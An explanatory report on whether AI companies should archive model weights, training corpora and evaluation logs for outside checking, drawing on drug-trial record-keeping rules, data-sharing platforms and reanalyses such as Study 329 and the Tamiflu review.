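# Archiving AI model weights, training data and evaluation logs for independent replication: what the drug-trial precedent supports

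## What AI companies report, and what an archive would keep

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies publish test results for their models, but outsiders often cannot repeat the tests or see the records behind them. One possible remedy is an archive in which the company keeps the model, its training data and its test records, so that an outside researcher could check a published result months or years later. The nearest precedent is drug development, where companies must keep their clinical trial records and show them to regulators, and outside researchers can see some of them too. It is far from clear that the same duty would work for AI, because companies treat most of the equivalent records as trade secrets and regard their most capable models as dangerous if misused.

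### One score and what stands behind it

In September 2026 the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its training, abilities and risks, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools such as web search and 60.9% without them. The exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects and is difficult even for specialists.

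Anthropic explains much of how it arrived at 65.0%. The model could search the web, fetch pages and run code, within a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write). An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked the answers. Anthropic blocked websites that it knew discussed the exam, and published the list. It also had another model, Claude Opus 5, read every transcript for signs that Fable had found leaked answers, and it re-marked the confirmed cases as wrong. But the card does not include the answers, the marks or the flagged transcripts, so a reader cannot check whether the method yields 65% rather than 64% or 67%.

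The previous model, Fable 5, scored 63.8% with tools, which differs from the new model's score by 1.2 points, or 30 of the 2,500 questions. A slightly more lenient marker, or a few dozen borderline cases of leaked answers, could create or erase a gap that small. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations in the card.

To check the score properly, an outsider might want the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. But the weights alone don't determine a score. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable, a gap probably too wide to be chance. An archive that kept the weights but not the safeguards would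 preserve a different system from the one most people used. Anthropic also takes snapshots of a model during training, so the archive would have to record which snapshot produced each figure.

The training corpus is all the material a model learned from, including text, images, synthetic data and practice tasks. Anthropic describes its corpus only in outline, as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. The corpus matters for interpreting test scores because a model trained on the questions may be recalling the answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on ArXivMath, a test that its makers draw each month from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. The problems came from June 2026, and the model's training data also runs to that month. Anthropic says that some of the abstracts may have slipped into training and that it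 has not verified whether they did, which only somebody with access to the corpus could do.

An evaluation log records each task, prompt, model output, tool call, score and setting in a test run. The figures in the card average five trials unless Anthropic notes otherwise. For Humanity's Last Exam, that would mean 12,500 marked answers, each with its own record of searches and reasoning.

The harness is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, memory and retries during a test. Small choices in it affect the result. For ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program's source code from the finished program, Anthropic used the benchmark's usual harness but lifted its six-hour limit. It also left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs did badly on the hidden tests. Both choices look reasonable, but a later checker who did not know about them would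 get a different score and might misidentify the reason.

Some of what a checker needs may belong to another company. DRACO, a test of long research reports, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its judge. Gemini 3 Pro is no longer available, so Anthropic substituted Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the choice of judge can move absolute scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. Even if Anthropic archived everything it owned, a future checker could not reproduce scores on DRACO's original scale.

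Settings can also be lost when a number is copied from a technical document into a comparison table. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Fable 5.2's 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 came from a run at the "Xhigh" effort setting, while the 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came from a run at "Medium". For a cybersecurity test in the same launch, the companies did not use the same tasks.

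### Keeping, depositing, showing and publishing

The word "sharing" covers several acts that have very different costs for a company.

Retention means that the company itself keeps a record for a set time. This protects against loss but does little to stop the company from altering the record or refusing to show it. A hash, which is a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, helps detect alteration. If a company publishes the hash of its logs on the day it announces a score, it cannot later swap the logs undetected, though it could have falsified them before publishing the hash.

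Deposit means placing a record, or a copy of it, with a custodian outside the company. The custodian need not be able to read it, so an encrypted copy in a vault counts. The record then survives if the company goes bankrupt or changes its mind. However, deposit also creates a second location from which somebody could steal the record. That risk is minor for a log of test answers but serious for the weights of a frontier model.

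Controlled access means letting approved people examine a record under conditions, without publishing it. A company can provide this without depositing the record, by inviting reviewers to examine it on its own premises. A custodian can also hold a deposit for years without anyone examining it.

Once a record is public, anyone can copy it and nobody can take it back. Releasing weights is a drastic step because anyone with a copy of the weights that Fable and Mythos share can run them without the safeguards that Anthropic puts around Fable.

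An AI company's most natural objection to archiving is that it would give away the product. This objection is strong against public release, weaker against deposit, where the concern is theft, and barely applies to retention. A proposal for an "archive" therefore means little unless it specifies which of these acts it requires for which artefact.

### What a checker could do with the archive

The reason to keep anything is that somebody may later want to check something, and the possible checks differ in what they consume.

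| Check | What the checker does | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | Works out the reported figure again from the original records | Evaluation log and marking rules |
| Rerun | Repeats the same test on the same model in the same harness | Weights, or access to an unchanged running copy; safeguards, harness, test questions and marker |
| Fresh test | Tests the same model with new tasks or methods of the checker's choosing | Weights, or access to an unchanged running copy; enough of the harness to run it fairly |
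| Retraining | Builds the model again from its corpus and recipe | Training corpus, code and settings, and computing power on the scale of the original |

Recalculation takes little work and would catch arithmetic slips, missing questions and odd marking decisions. It would also let the checker mark the same answers by different rules, which is valuable because the original rules may be flawed. When Anthropic's staff read through Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a programming test, they found that hidden tests written around one reference solution had rejected some solutions that were equally good or more thorough. They may well be right, and with the logs an outsider could check their finding and look for bad solutions that passed. But recalculation cannot show that the logs are complete, so it would not detect a company that ran the test eight times and filed only the best run.

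A rerun gets around that problem because the checker produces new logs. Outsiders already rerun tests on publicly sold models without any archive. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the public leaderboard gives 51.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 44.5% for Fable 5, while Anthropic measured 52.3% and 42.0% and attributes the differences to noise. But outsiders may not be able to do this for long with any given model. Fable 5.1 had a successor within ten weeks, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a model that stays on sale can change while keeping the same name. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch on the difficulty of testing Fable 5 from outside, notes that Anthropic can retune the model's safety filters at any time, so a score measured with the filters on may not hold later. A rerun also repeats every fault of the original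 test. If the questions leaked into the training data, the second score will be inflated too.

A fresh test is useful because it uses questions the model cannot have seen, so it shows whether the ability behind the score is real, which is usually what people care about. If the new score differs from the original, the result is harder to interpret, because the new questions may be harder than the old ones. A fresh test also doesn't show whether the company reported its original score correctly.

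Retraining is the only way to test claims about causes, such as a claim that a particular training method made a model more honest. Retraining a frontier model would cost so much that hardly anyone outside the largest companies could attempt it, and the result would be similar but not identical to the original, because training involves a good deal of randomness. In most disputes, a better use of the corpus is to search it for the test questions. Such a search would have answered Anthropic's own doubt about ArXivMath at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining.

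These checks map fairly well onto the distinction between reproducibility and replicability. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), ordered by the US Congress, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each gather their own data. Recalculation tests reproducibility, and in many cases the results should agree almost to the last digit. A fresh test checks replicability. A rerun falls between the two. It uses the same questions and software, but language models' word choices are usually partly random, so the answers are new data and the score will vary. Retraining starts from the same inputs but produces a new model to study, so neither term fits it well.

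*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a more recent framework for experiments on how access to AI affects people's performance, adds robustness, which means analysing the same data in a different but defensible way. It draws on large projects in the social and behavioural sciences, in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original but only 34% came close to the original numbers. Benchmark scores are a different kind of data, so the percentages may not carry over, but the DRACO judges produced a similar pattern, with stable rankings and unstable scores. The framework also reports almost no correlation between reproducibility, robustness and replicability. If that holds for AI tests, a company whose logs reproduce its scores exactly has given little evidence that its model would do well on somebody else's questions.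 According to the framework, reproducibility for closed models depends on logs, prompts and metadata, because outsiders do not have the weights.

### A proof, and the story of how it was found

Some AI results need no archive. On 8 September 2026 the US company OpenAI announced that its agents (copies of a model that work on a task with tools and little supervision) had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that it can: a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unbounded speed in a finite time.

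OpenAI released the proof as a written argument and as a file in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. Anyone can run the check, and its outcome doesn't depend on who or what wrote the file, so the theorem would stand even if OpenAI deleted the model behind it. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result although the model was not available to the public.

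*Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes a simpler example from July 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind never send two different points to the same place. He announced it in a tweet and linked to an online calculator with the formula and the points filled in. Other people had confirmed the counterexample within a day.

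OpenAI also described how its proof was produced. It said that a group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. Lean cannot verify this, because the claim is about events inside a company. The evidence for it is the log, which contains 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output on this problem alone.

OpenAI's description also includes details that the short version, "AI agents solved it in 88 hours", leaves out. The 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents, which were working on all the open Millennium Prize problems, and exclude another 17 hours of Lean work by a different model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI staff chose which variants of the problem each group of agents would work on. When a smaller team of agents unexpectedly settled a related question about the Euler equations, staff moved agents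 over from other problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Staff later used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and share them with other groups, and the group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance. Partway through, OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version. OpenAI volunteered all of this, and none of it is discreditable. The short version could describe anything from AI working alone to a research team directing very fast AI assistants, and readers need the prompts and their timestamps to judge where this work falls in that range.

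Researchers could verify the hours, the token count and the human interventions by recalculating them from the log. A rerun would be a poor substitute. It would require both versions of the model, the orchestration software and the stored copy of the internet that the agents could read, because today's internet contains the answer. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. A failed rerun would hardly refute the original claim, since one success in one attempt is compatible with a wide range of success rates.

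A fresh test would better measure how far OpenAI's models have progressed, which is what the company says it wanted to convey. The tester would need the model and a supply of unsolved problems. The training data matters too, because OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from other mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. That admission has added to a dispute over credit. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a test of whether researchers can safely bring unpublished work to the companies' tools.

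Most of what AI companies report resembles the 88 hours more than the theorem. A benchmark score, a refusal rate or a finding that a model did not deceive its testers describes what happened in certain runs, and outsiders cannot confirm it with a proof checker.

### The argument from the drug precedent

The case for copying drug regulation rests on five premises.

1. Company reports about AI models need outside checks. In medicine the need is easy to illustrate. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* cites a prominent paper that credited the painkiller celecoxib with less major bleeding on six months of data, where regulators who looked at the one-year results specified in the trial's plan could not confirm the benefit. An AI company that chooses its own tests, settings and stopping points has similar room for manoeuvre. It might still turn out that competitors and customers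 expose bad numbers quickly enough without an archive.

2. Records that companies keep, and that outsiders can reach, lead to such checks. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* says that the US Food and Drug Administration routinely obtains data on individual participants and reproduces the analyses itself. Outside the regulator the picture is less encouraging. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* found that companies rarely shared the data behind European drug approvals, even when they had policies promising to, although the few reanalyses that proved possible mostly agreed with the originals.

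3. AI artefacts can play the part that trial records play. An evaluation log looks like a promising match for trial data. Weights are a stranger case, because they are the product as well as the evidence about it.

4. Outsiders can check the artefacts without public release. If a serious check of a frontier model required publishing its weights, the cost in security could easily exceed the value of the check.

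5. Someone can compel the deposit. Drug companies hand over records because they cannot sell a drug without approval, and an AI company may face no comparable gate.

The drug-trial precedent can support archiving some artefacts more strongly than others. If evaluation logs are comparable to trial records but model weights are not, the precedent supports archiving the logs, and the case for archiving weights needs a different argument. The first four premises bear on whether an archive would be useful, and the fifth on whether a company could refuse to take part. The discussion below takes the premises in turn, beginning with how drug companies keep their trial records and who can see them.

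## How drug-trial records are kept, inspected and shared

The drug-trial precedent consists of three systems with different rules. Companies must keep trial records and open them to inspectors. To get a drug approved, they must also send some of those records to the regulator, and the US regulator asks for much more than the European one. Sharing data with outside researchers came later and remains mostly voluntary. Someone who cites "the drug precedent" in favour of AI archives could mean any of these systems.

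### Keeping the records

A trial's sponsor is the company, university or other body that takes responsibility for it. An investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at a particular hospital or clinic. Both follow good clinical practice, a standard for trials in people that drug regulators first agreed in 1996 through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the whole EU, publishes the current text as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The main part has applied in the EU since July 2025, and an annex on matters such as remote data collection will apply from January 2027. According to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the standard as final guidance in September 2025.

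The guideline asks sponsors and investigators to keep "essential records", which should let someone judge afterwards how the trial ran and whether its results are reliable. These include the signed protocol (the trial's plan) and every amendment, the consent forms, the master list of treatment assignments, the data with a history of corrections, and the programs that produced the statistics. They also include source records, such as the hospital charts where staff first wrote a measurement down. An inspector who doubts a figure in the final report can therefore trace it back to the dated output of a statistical program, then to the dataset and the database entry, and finally to a patient's chart.

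Investigators keep their own records, including those that identify patients, and under the guideline a sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data captured during a trial, "in order to prevent undetectable changes". To alter an investigator's entry, a sponsor needs a reason, the investigator's agreement in advance and a note of the change. After staff learn which patients received which treatment, changes to the data or the planned analysis should be exceptional, and the trial report should disclose them. A sponsor would usually need help from the hospitals to falsify a result without leaving traces, whereas an AI company that tests its own model on its own computers has no such second party.

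How long trial records must be kept depends on the country. In the EU, the Clinical Trials Regulation's article *Archiving of the clinical trial master file* requires the sponsor and the investigator to keep the master file, which holds the essential records, for at least 25 years after the trial ends and to be able to produce it when the authorities ask. The UK has just adopted the same period. *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*, from the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, applies it to trials whose sponsors applied for permission on or after 28 April 2026. For earlier trials, the master file must generally be kept for at least five years, but medical files and records supporting an authorised drug must be kept longer.

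The US minimum is much shorter. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Recordkeeping and record retention*, a sponsor keeps its records for two years after the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA doesn't approve it, the two years start when the sponsor has stopped supplying the drug for trials and told the FDA. Penn State gives a similar two-year rule for investigators. A company that runs trials in both the US and Europe presumably follows the European period, at least for its European sites.

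Keeping a digital file usable for 25 years takes work, because the software that reads it will probably disappear first. ECRIN's *Guideline on the content, management and archiving*, a summary of the European rules on master files, lists three acceptable methods. The sponsor can maintain the original computer system, imitate it on newer machines, or move the records to new formats and check that nothing was lost. The British rules also require a sponsor to name a person responsible for the archive and restrict access to appointed staff, auditors and inspectors. If the sponsor goes out of business, the duty to keep the records passes to the trial's chief investigator. Accidental destruction can count as a serious breach that the sponsor has to report.

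The master file must be kept and officials may inspect it, but none of these rules gives the public a right to see the records. Under the US rules, set out in FindLaw's *Inspection of sponsor's records and reports*, an authorised FDA officer may see, copy and verify a sponsor's trial records at reasonable times, and the FDA can demand copies in writing. If an investigator fails to keep or produce records, the sponsor must stop shipping the drug to that investigator. Inspectors visit only a small share of trial sites, so much of the rule's effect comes from the possibility of an inspection.

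### Why the tester keeps the samples

A study can be worthless even if its records are complete and honest, because the pills tested may not have been the product named on the label. The US rule on reserve samples addresses this problem for a narrow class of studies, those of bioavailability and bioequivalence. Bioavailability studies measure how much of a drug reaches the place where it acts, usually through the bloodstream, and how quickly. Bioequivalence studies test whether two products behave alike in this respect. A maker of generic drugs usually wins approval by showing that its product is equivalent to the brand-name original, without repeating the original's large trials. Approval therefore depends heavily on one fairly small study, which the company often pays a contract laboratory to run.

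FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) reports that in several instances a sponsor had sent the laboratory the brand-name drug disguised as its own product, so the laboratory compared the brand-name drug with itself. The laboratory's notebooks could have been accurate, and recalculating the results from its data would not have exposed the fraud.

The FDA's answer was to have whoever performs the study keep some of what it tested. It works as follows:

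1. The sponsor ships a supply of its own product and of the comparison drug. It must not set the reserve aside itself.
2. The laboratory chooses at random which containers to use in the study and which to keep.
3. It stores the reserve in the original containers, in enough quantity for the FDA to run all the product's release tests (the quality checks on a batch) five times over.
4. It keeps the reserve for at least five years after approval, or five years after the study if the drug is not approved.
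5. FDA staff ordinarily collect samples when they inspect the site before approval. If the company or laboratory refuses to hand them over, the FDA can reject the application or withdraw an approval it has already given.

Manufacturers objected that the sponsor was the natural choice to keep the samples, because it made the drug and could control its storage. The FDA refused because a sponsor holding the samples could swap or alter them before an inspector saw them. A laboratory without suitable storage may hire an independent third party to keep the samples, but the application must include that party's name and address.

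Companies also complained that many drugs would expire before the five years ended. The FDA accepted that an old sample might have lost strength, but pointed out that a generic and its original usually differ in their binders, fillers or other inactive ingredients, so a chemist can still tell which one the laboratory received. A sample can therefore show what was tested even when it is too old to be used in repeating the study. A stored copy of a model's weights could in principle also be used to identify which model was tested.

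The rule doesn't separate samples from the sponsor when the sponsor runs the study in-house, because it then keeps its own. In ordinary trials of whether a drug works, the ICH guideline also leaves samples with the sponsor, or with the manufacturer if the drug is already on sale. Compliance has also been poor. FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) reports that inspectors frequently find no reserve samples at the testing site, in many cases because staff have sent them back to the sponsor. Some doctors who run these studies from their own clinics don't realise that the rule covers them. These failures, three decades after the final rule, show that moving custody away from the company is not enough without inspections to enforce it.

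### What the regulator receives

Inspectors have to go and look at a trial master file, but the material a company submits with an application is already on the regulator's computers, so it is much easier to check thoroughly.

A company usually submits a clinical study report for each important trial. This technical document covers the methods, the results and any departures from the plan, and can run to thousands of pages with its appendices. The FDA also expects patient-level data, the records for each participant from which the company calculated its results. In most drug applications, data from studies that started after 17 December 2016 must follow formats that the FDA supports, chiefly those of CDISC, a standards organisation. The FDA can refuse to review an application whose data do not conform.

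The format of trial data largely determines how quickly a reviewer can start work. One CDISC standard covers the observations as staff collected them, with laboratory results, side effects and so on in separate tables that use the same column names in every trial. A second standard covers the datasets prepared for analysis, where a column might give the number of days until each patient relapsed. Documentation links the two, so a reviewer can see how the company derived the number of days from the original observations.

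An FDA statistician can then recalculate the main result and check how it changes under other analyses. These might count patients who dropped out as treatment failures, leave out a hospital with suspicious data, or use the original protocol's definition of relapse instead of a later one the company used. The FDA publishes its reviews of newly approved drugs, with some redactions, so outsiders can read what its statisticians thought. Outsiders can't get the patient-level data from the FDA, which treats it as confidential.

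EMA, by contrast, said in a notice on its raw-data pilot that its clinical assessments rest mainly on summaries and study reports (EMA, 2022). When companies do supply data on individual patients, they typically send them as PDF listings, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. These listings are readable but can't easily be analysed with software. European law already allows regulators to ask for the underlying data. Without those data, an assessor who wants a different analysis has to ask the company to run it, which is a weaker check than running it independently.

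EMA began testing the American approach in September 2022, in a pilot that companies and assessment teams join voluntarily. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* covers the first five applications, up to December 2023. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some added value for assessment, such as a better understanding of the evidence or fewer questions to send to the company, and 93% saw some for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Participants thought statistical reanalysis was most useful for complicated applications and for drugs whose benefits do not clearly outweigh their risks. These are opinions from people who had mostly agreed to take part, and they don't show that the data changed a decision on any drug.

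The interim report also describes European regulators' need for more experts in statistical programming, biostatistics and the modelling of how drugs move through the body. It therefore suggests simple, standard summaries of the data for every application and deeper analysis for selected ones. A regulator that suddenly received large volumes of raw records would have trouble using them all, and I see no reason to expect an AI regulator to find this easier.

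Psarelli (2025) told drug companies in *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* that the pilot had reached ten applications by June 2025. Six were full applications for new marketing authorisations, two were for biosimilars (close copies of biological drugs) and two were for changes to drugs already authorised. EMA has extended the pilot until further notice.

A broader duty may come from the reform of EU drug law. Under the European Commission's proposal, companies would submit patient-level data with every initial application. EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, reports in *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) that Parliament approved the final legislation on 25 November 2026 and that most of it will apply from December 2028. Routine submission under the new law is therefore unlikely to begin before then.

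### What outside researchers can get

EMA has been slower than the FDA to collect patient-level data but much more willing to publish study reports. Its Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, covers the clinical reports in applications submitted from January 2015. Once EMA finishes with an application, it puts the reports on a public website. Anyone who registers can read them on screen, and people who identify themselves can download them for non-commercial research. Before publication, companies propose redactions to protect patients' identities and commercially confidential information, and EMA decides whether to accept the commercial ones.

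A reader can use a study report to check whether a journal article left out an unfavourable outcome or changed the main measure after the trial began, but needs the patient-level data to recalculate the results. EMA intended to release that data in a second phase of the policy, but has not put that phase into effect. It also suspended most publication of study reports in late 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed in September 2023, starting with drugs that contained new active substances. It kept publishing reports on COVID-19 products during the suspension.

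Medical journals have some influence over whether patient-level data is shared, because companies and academics want to publish in them. In January 2016 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, proposed requiring authors to share the data behind their results within six months of publication. The final rule is much weaker, because authors can comply by stating that they will not share their data. Since July 2018, a trial paper in a member journal has had to include a statement of whether the authors will share patient-level data and, if so, which data, when, with whom and for what purposes. Trials that began enrolling patients in 2019 or later must also include a data-sharing plan when they register.

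Funders can go further, since they pay for the work. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, has required applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing it. The plan becomes a condition of the grant. NIH expects researchers to share the data by the time they publish or when the grant ends, whichever comes first, but accepts justified limits, for example where patients have not consented to sharing. The policy doesn't cover trials that drug companies fund themselves, which include most of the trials behind new drug approvals.

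For those trials, researchers mostly rely on platforms that companies have joined voluntarily. The drug company GSK opened an online request system in 2013, which grew into ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a site shared by several companies. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project began in 2011 with data from the device maker Medtronic and has handled requests for Johnson & Johnson's trials since 2014. Vivli, a non-profit platform that opened in 2018, takes data from companies and universities. All three offer controlled access and differ mainly in who decides on requests and where the data are stored.

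### One request, from proposal to publication

Suppose a university team doubts a published claim that a Johnson & Johnson drug works as well in patients over 75 as in younger ones. The team finds the trial in YODA's catalogue and submits a proposal that lists its question, the trials it needs, the planned statistical analysis, its members and their conflicts of interest. Writing down the methods before seeing the data makes it harder for the team to try twenty analyses and report the most damaging one. YODA publishes the proposals it approves, so readers can later compare the plan with the paper.

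Johnson & Johnson then checks practical matters, such as whether it has the data in usable form and can share them without exposing patients' identities. The company has handed the decision itself to YODA, whose reviewers consider whether the purpose is scientific and whether the requested data could answer the question. This arrangement matters a good deal when the requested check might embarrass the company. Vivli lets contributors choose between an independent panel and their own review process, so a company may be judging requests for its own data.

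If YODA approves, the university signs a data use agreement. The team promises not to share the data, use them for commercial purposes or lawsuits, or try to identify patients. Meanwhile, the company prepares a de-identified copy, typically by replacing patient numbers, shifting dates and removing free-text notes. De-identification can prevent an exact recalculation. For instance, if the company has grouped the oldest patients' ages together, the team may be unable to reproduce an analysis that used exact ages.

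The team then logs in to a secure workspace, a remote computer that holds the data and the statistical software. The team can run whatever analyses the agreement allows and take out tables and charts, but it can't download the patient-level data. Access is limited, normally to a year at first, but the team can ask for an extension. Some contributors to Vivli do allow downloads.

Finally, the team writes up its results, which it has agreed to make public. The company can't veto the conclusions. Readers of the paper can't inspect the data, but another team can submit its own request and repeat the analysis in the same kind of workspace. This process is available only for trials that Johnson & Johnson has listed.

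### Who can check what

Almost all compulsory checking takes place between a company and its regulator, which can refuse to approve the company's drug. Independent researchers have a right to read certain study reports, but generally no right to a company's patient-level data.

| Arrangement | Who can look | What they can check | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial master file | Inspectors and auditors | Whether reported figures trace back to patients' records, and whether the trial followed its plan | Yes, in the EU, UK and US, for different periods |
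| Reserve samples | FDA | Whether the laboratory tested the product that the sponsor named | Yes, for the bioavailability and bioequivalence studies that the rule covers |
| Data submitted to the FDA | FDA reviewers | Whether the results follow from the patient-level data and survive other methods of analysis | Yes, for companies seeking approval |
| Data submitted to EMA | European regulators | Mainly the study reports; patient-level data in the pilot or on request | Reports yes; structured patient-level data only if regulators ask |
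| Policy 0070 | Anyone who registers | Whether journal articles match the fuller study reports | Yes, for the applications it covers |
| Journal and NIH rules | Whoever the authors' plan allows | Depends on what the authors share | A statement or plan is; journals do not require sharing, and NIH enforces the plan it approved |
| YODA, Vivli and similar platforms | Approved researchers | Recalculation and new analyses of patient-level data | No, companies choose whether to join and which trials to list |

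Of the arrangements described here, only Policy 0070 is both compulsory for companies and open to the public, and the reports it covers omit the most sensitive material. An AI archive modeled only on the compulsory parts of the drug system would let officials examine the raw records, but outside researchers would see redacted reports and need the company's cooperation for anything more.

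## What outside checks of trial data have found

Drug trials provide more than a decade of evidence on the first two premises, that company reports need outside checks and that outsiders make such checks when they can get the records. In two famous cases, researchers who obtained the records concluded that published articles had made a drug look better than it was. Researchers who requested data from ordinary trials rarely got it, but when they did, the published results nearly always held up.

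### Paroxetine in adolescents

In the mid-1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) on adolescents with major depression in a trial that became known as Study 329. Doctors at 12 North American centres gave 275 patients paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 Martin Keller of Brown University and 21 co-authors reported in a psychiatric journal that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

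According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, a paper on trial reporting, New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported its data on depressed children.

 

The company agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle several charges. These included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to prepare a misleading article about the trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

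Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, re-examined the trial's protocol and records. The protocol specified two main measures: the fall in a patient's total score on a standard depression scale, and the share of patients whose score halved or dropped to 8 or below. Average scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference could easily have arisen by chance and was well below the 4 points the protocol defined as clinically meaningful. Neither paroxetine nor imipramine, the other drug tested, did significantly better than placebo on any measure specified in the protocol.

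The favourable results in the 2001 article came from four measures that did not appear in the protocol. According to the company's clinical study report, staff had put them in an analysis plan about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for that plan but never received it.

The team's efficacy figures matched those in GSK's study report. GSK had not altered the data, and a careful reader with the protocol and the study report could have spotted the problem without seeing any patient records.

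Side effects took more work to check, because someone has to translate what a doctor writes down into standard terms before anyone can count it. The company had coded suicidal behaviour under "emotional lability". The 2001 article also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common on placebo too. Le Noury's team recoded the doctors' original words without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They counted suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine, compared with 5 in the article and 7 in the company's report. On placebo they counted 2 of 87, compared with 1 in both earlier documents. Some of these cases required judgement, and the team acknowledged that other reasonable choices would give different totals.

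To check the coding, the team needed the case report forms, on which staff at each centre had recorded what happened to each patient. GSK provided about 77,000 pages through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team had no grant for the work, and one reviewer did most of the reading. Getting through the forms of 93 patients, a third of the total, took about a thousand hours, and at least a thousand pages were missing. The team found 23 side effects in patients on paroxetine that were missing from the company's tables, or 14% of those on these patients' forms. The tables also omitted 13% of the side effects in patients on placebo, so copying errors probably distorted the comparison less than the coding did.

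GSK had already rejected the criticism in 2013, writing that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". After the reanalysis, Keller and several co-authors objected that such work involves many decisions, with no agreed method for making them. This objection is fair for side effects but much weaker for efficacy, because the main decisions had been set out in the protocol beforehand. The reanalysts had interests of their own. One had testified against GSK in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents. They put their detailed tables and code online so that others could check them.

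The reanalysis probably changed little for patients. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* predicted no shift in prescribing, because the FDA had warned about the drug's risks in young people more than a decade earlier. Access to the records allowed outsiders to find the errors in the 2001 article, but not to correct it. The journal left the article unmarked until 30 September 2025, when it added a notice of concerns about it, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher. A judge has since dismissed the suit, and the journal had still not finished its own review in April 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

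### Oseltamivir and the study reports

Governments stockpiled Roche's flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in case of a pandemic, and Britain spent £424 million on it. They chose it partly because of evidence that it prevented serious complications. In 2003, Kaiser and colleagues had pooled ten Roche trials and reported that the drug cut hospital admissions by 59%.

Cochrane, which reviews evidence on medical treatments, had relied on that article. In 2009 the Japanese paediatrician Keiji Hayashi pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in journals. Cochrane's reviewers asked Roche for the rest. They received partial reports at first, got others from EMA, and obtained the full clinical study reports from Roche only in 2013, after a public campaign by *The BMJ*.

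Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published the resulting review in 2014 as *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They worked from study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. Across 20 oseltamivir trials, the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3 days. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions. Fewer patients on the drug reported pneumonia, but most trials had not confirmed the diagnosis properly. In the trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the difference was not statistically significant. Oseltamivir also caused nausea and vomiting.

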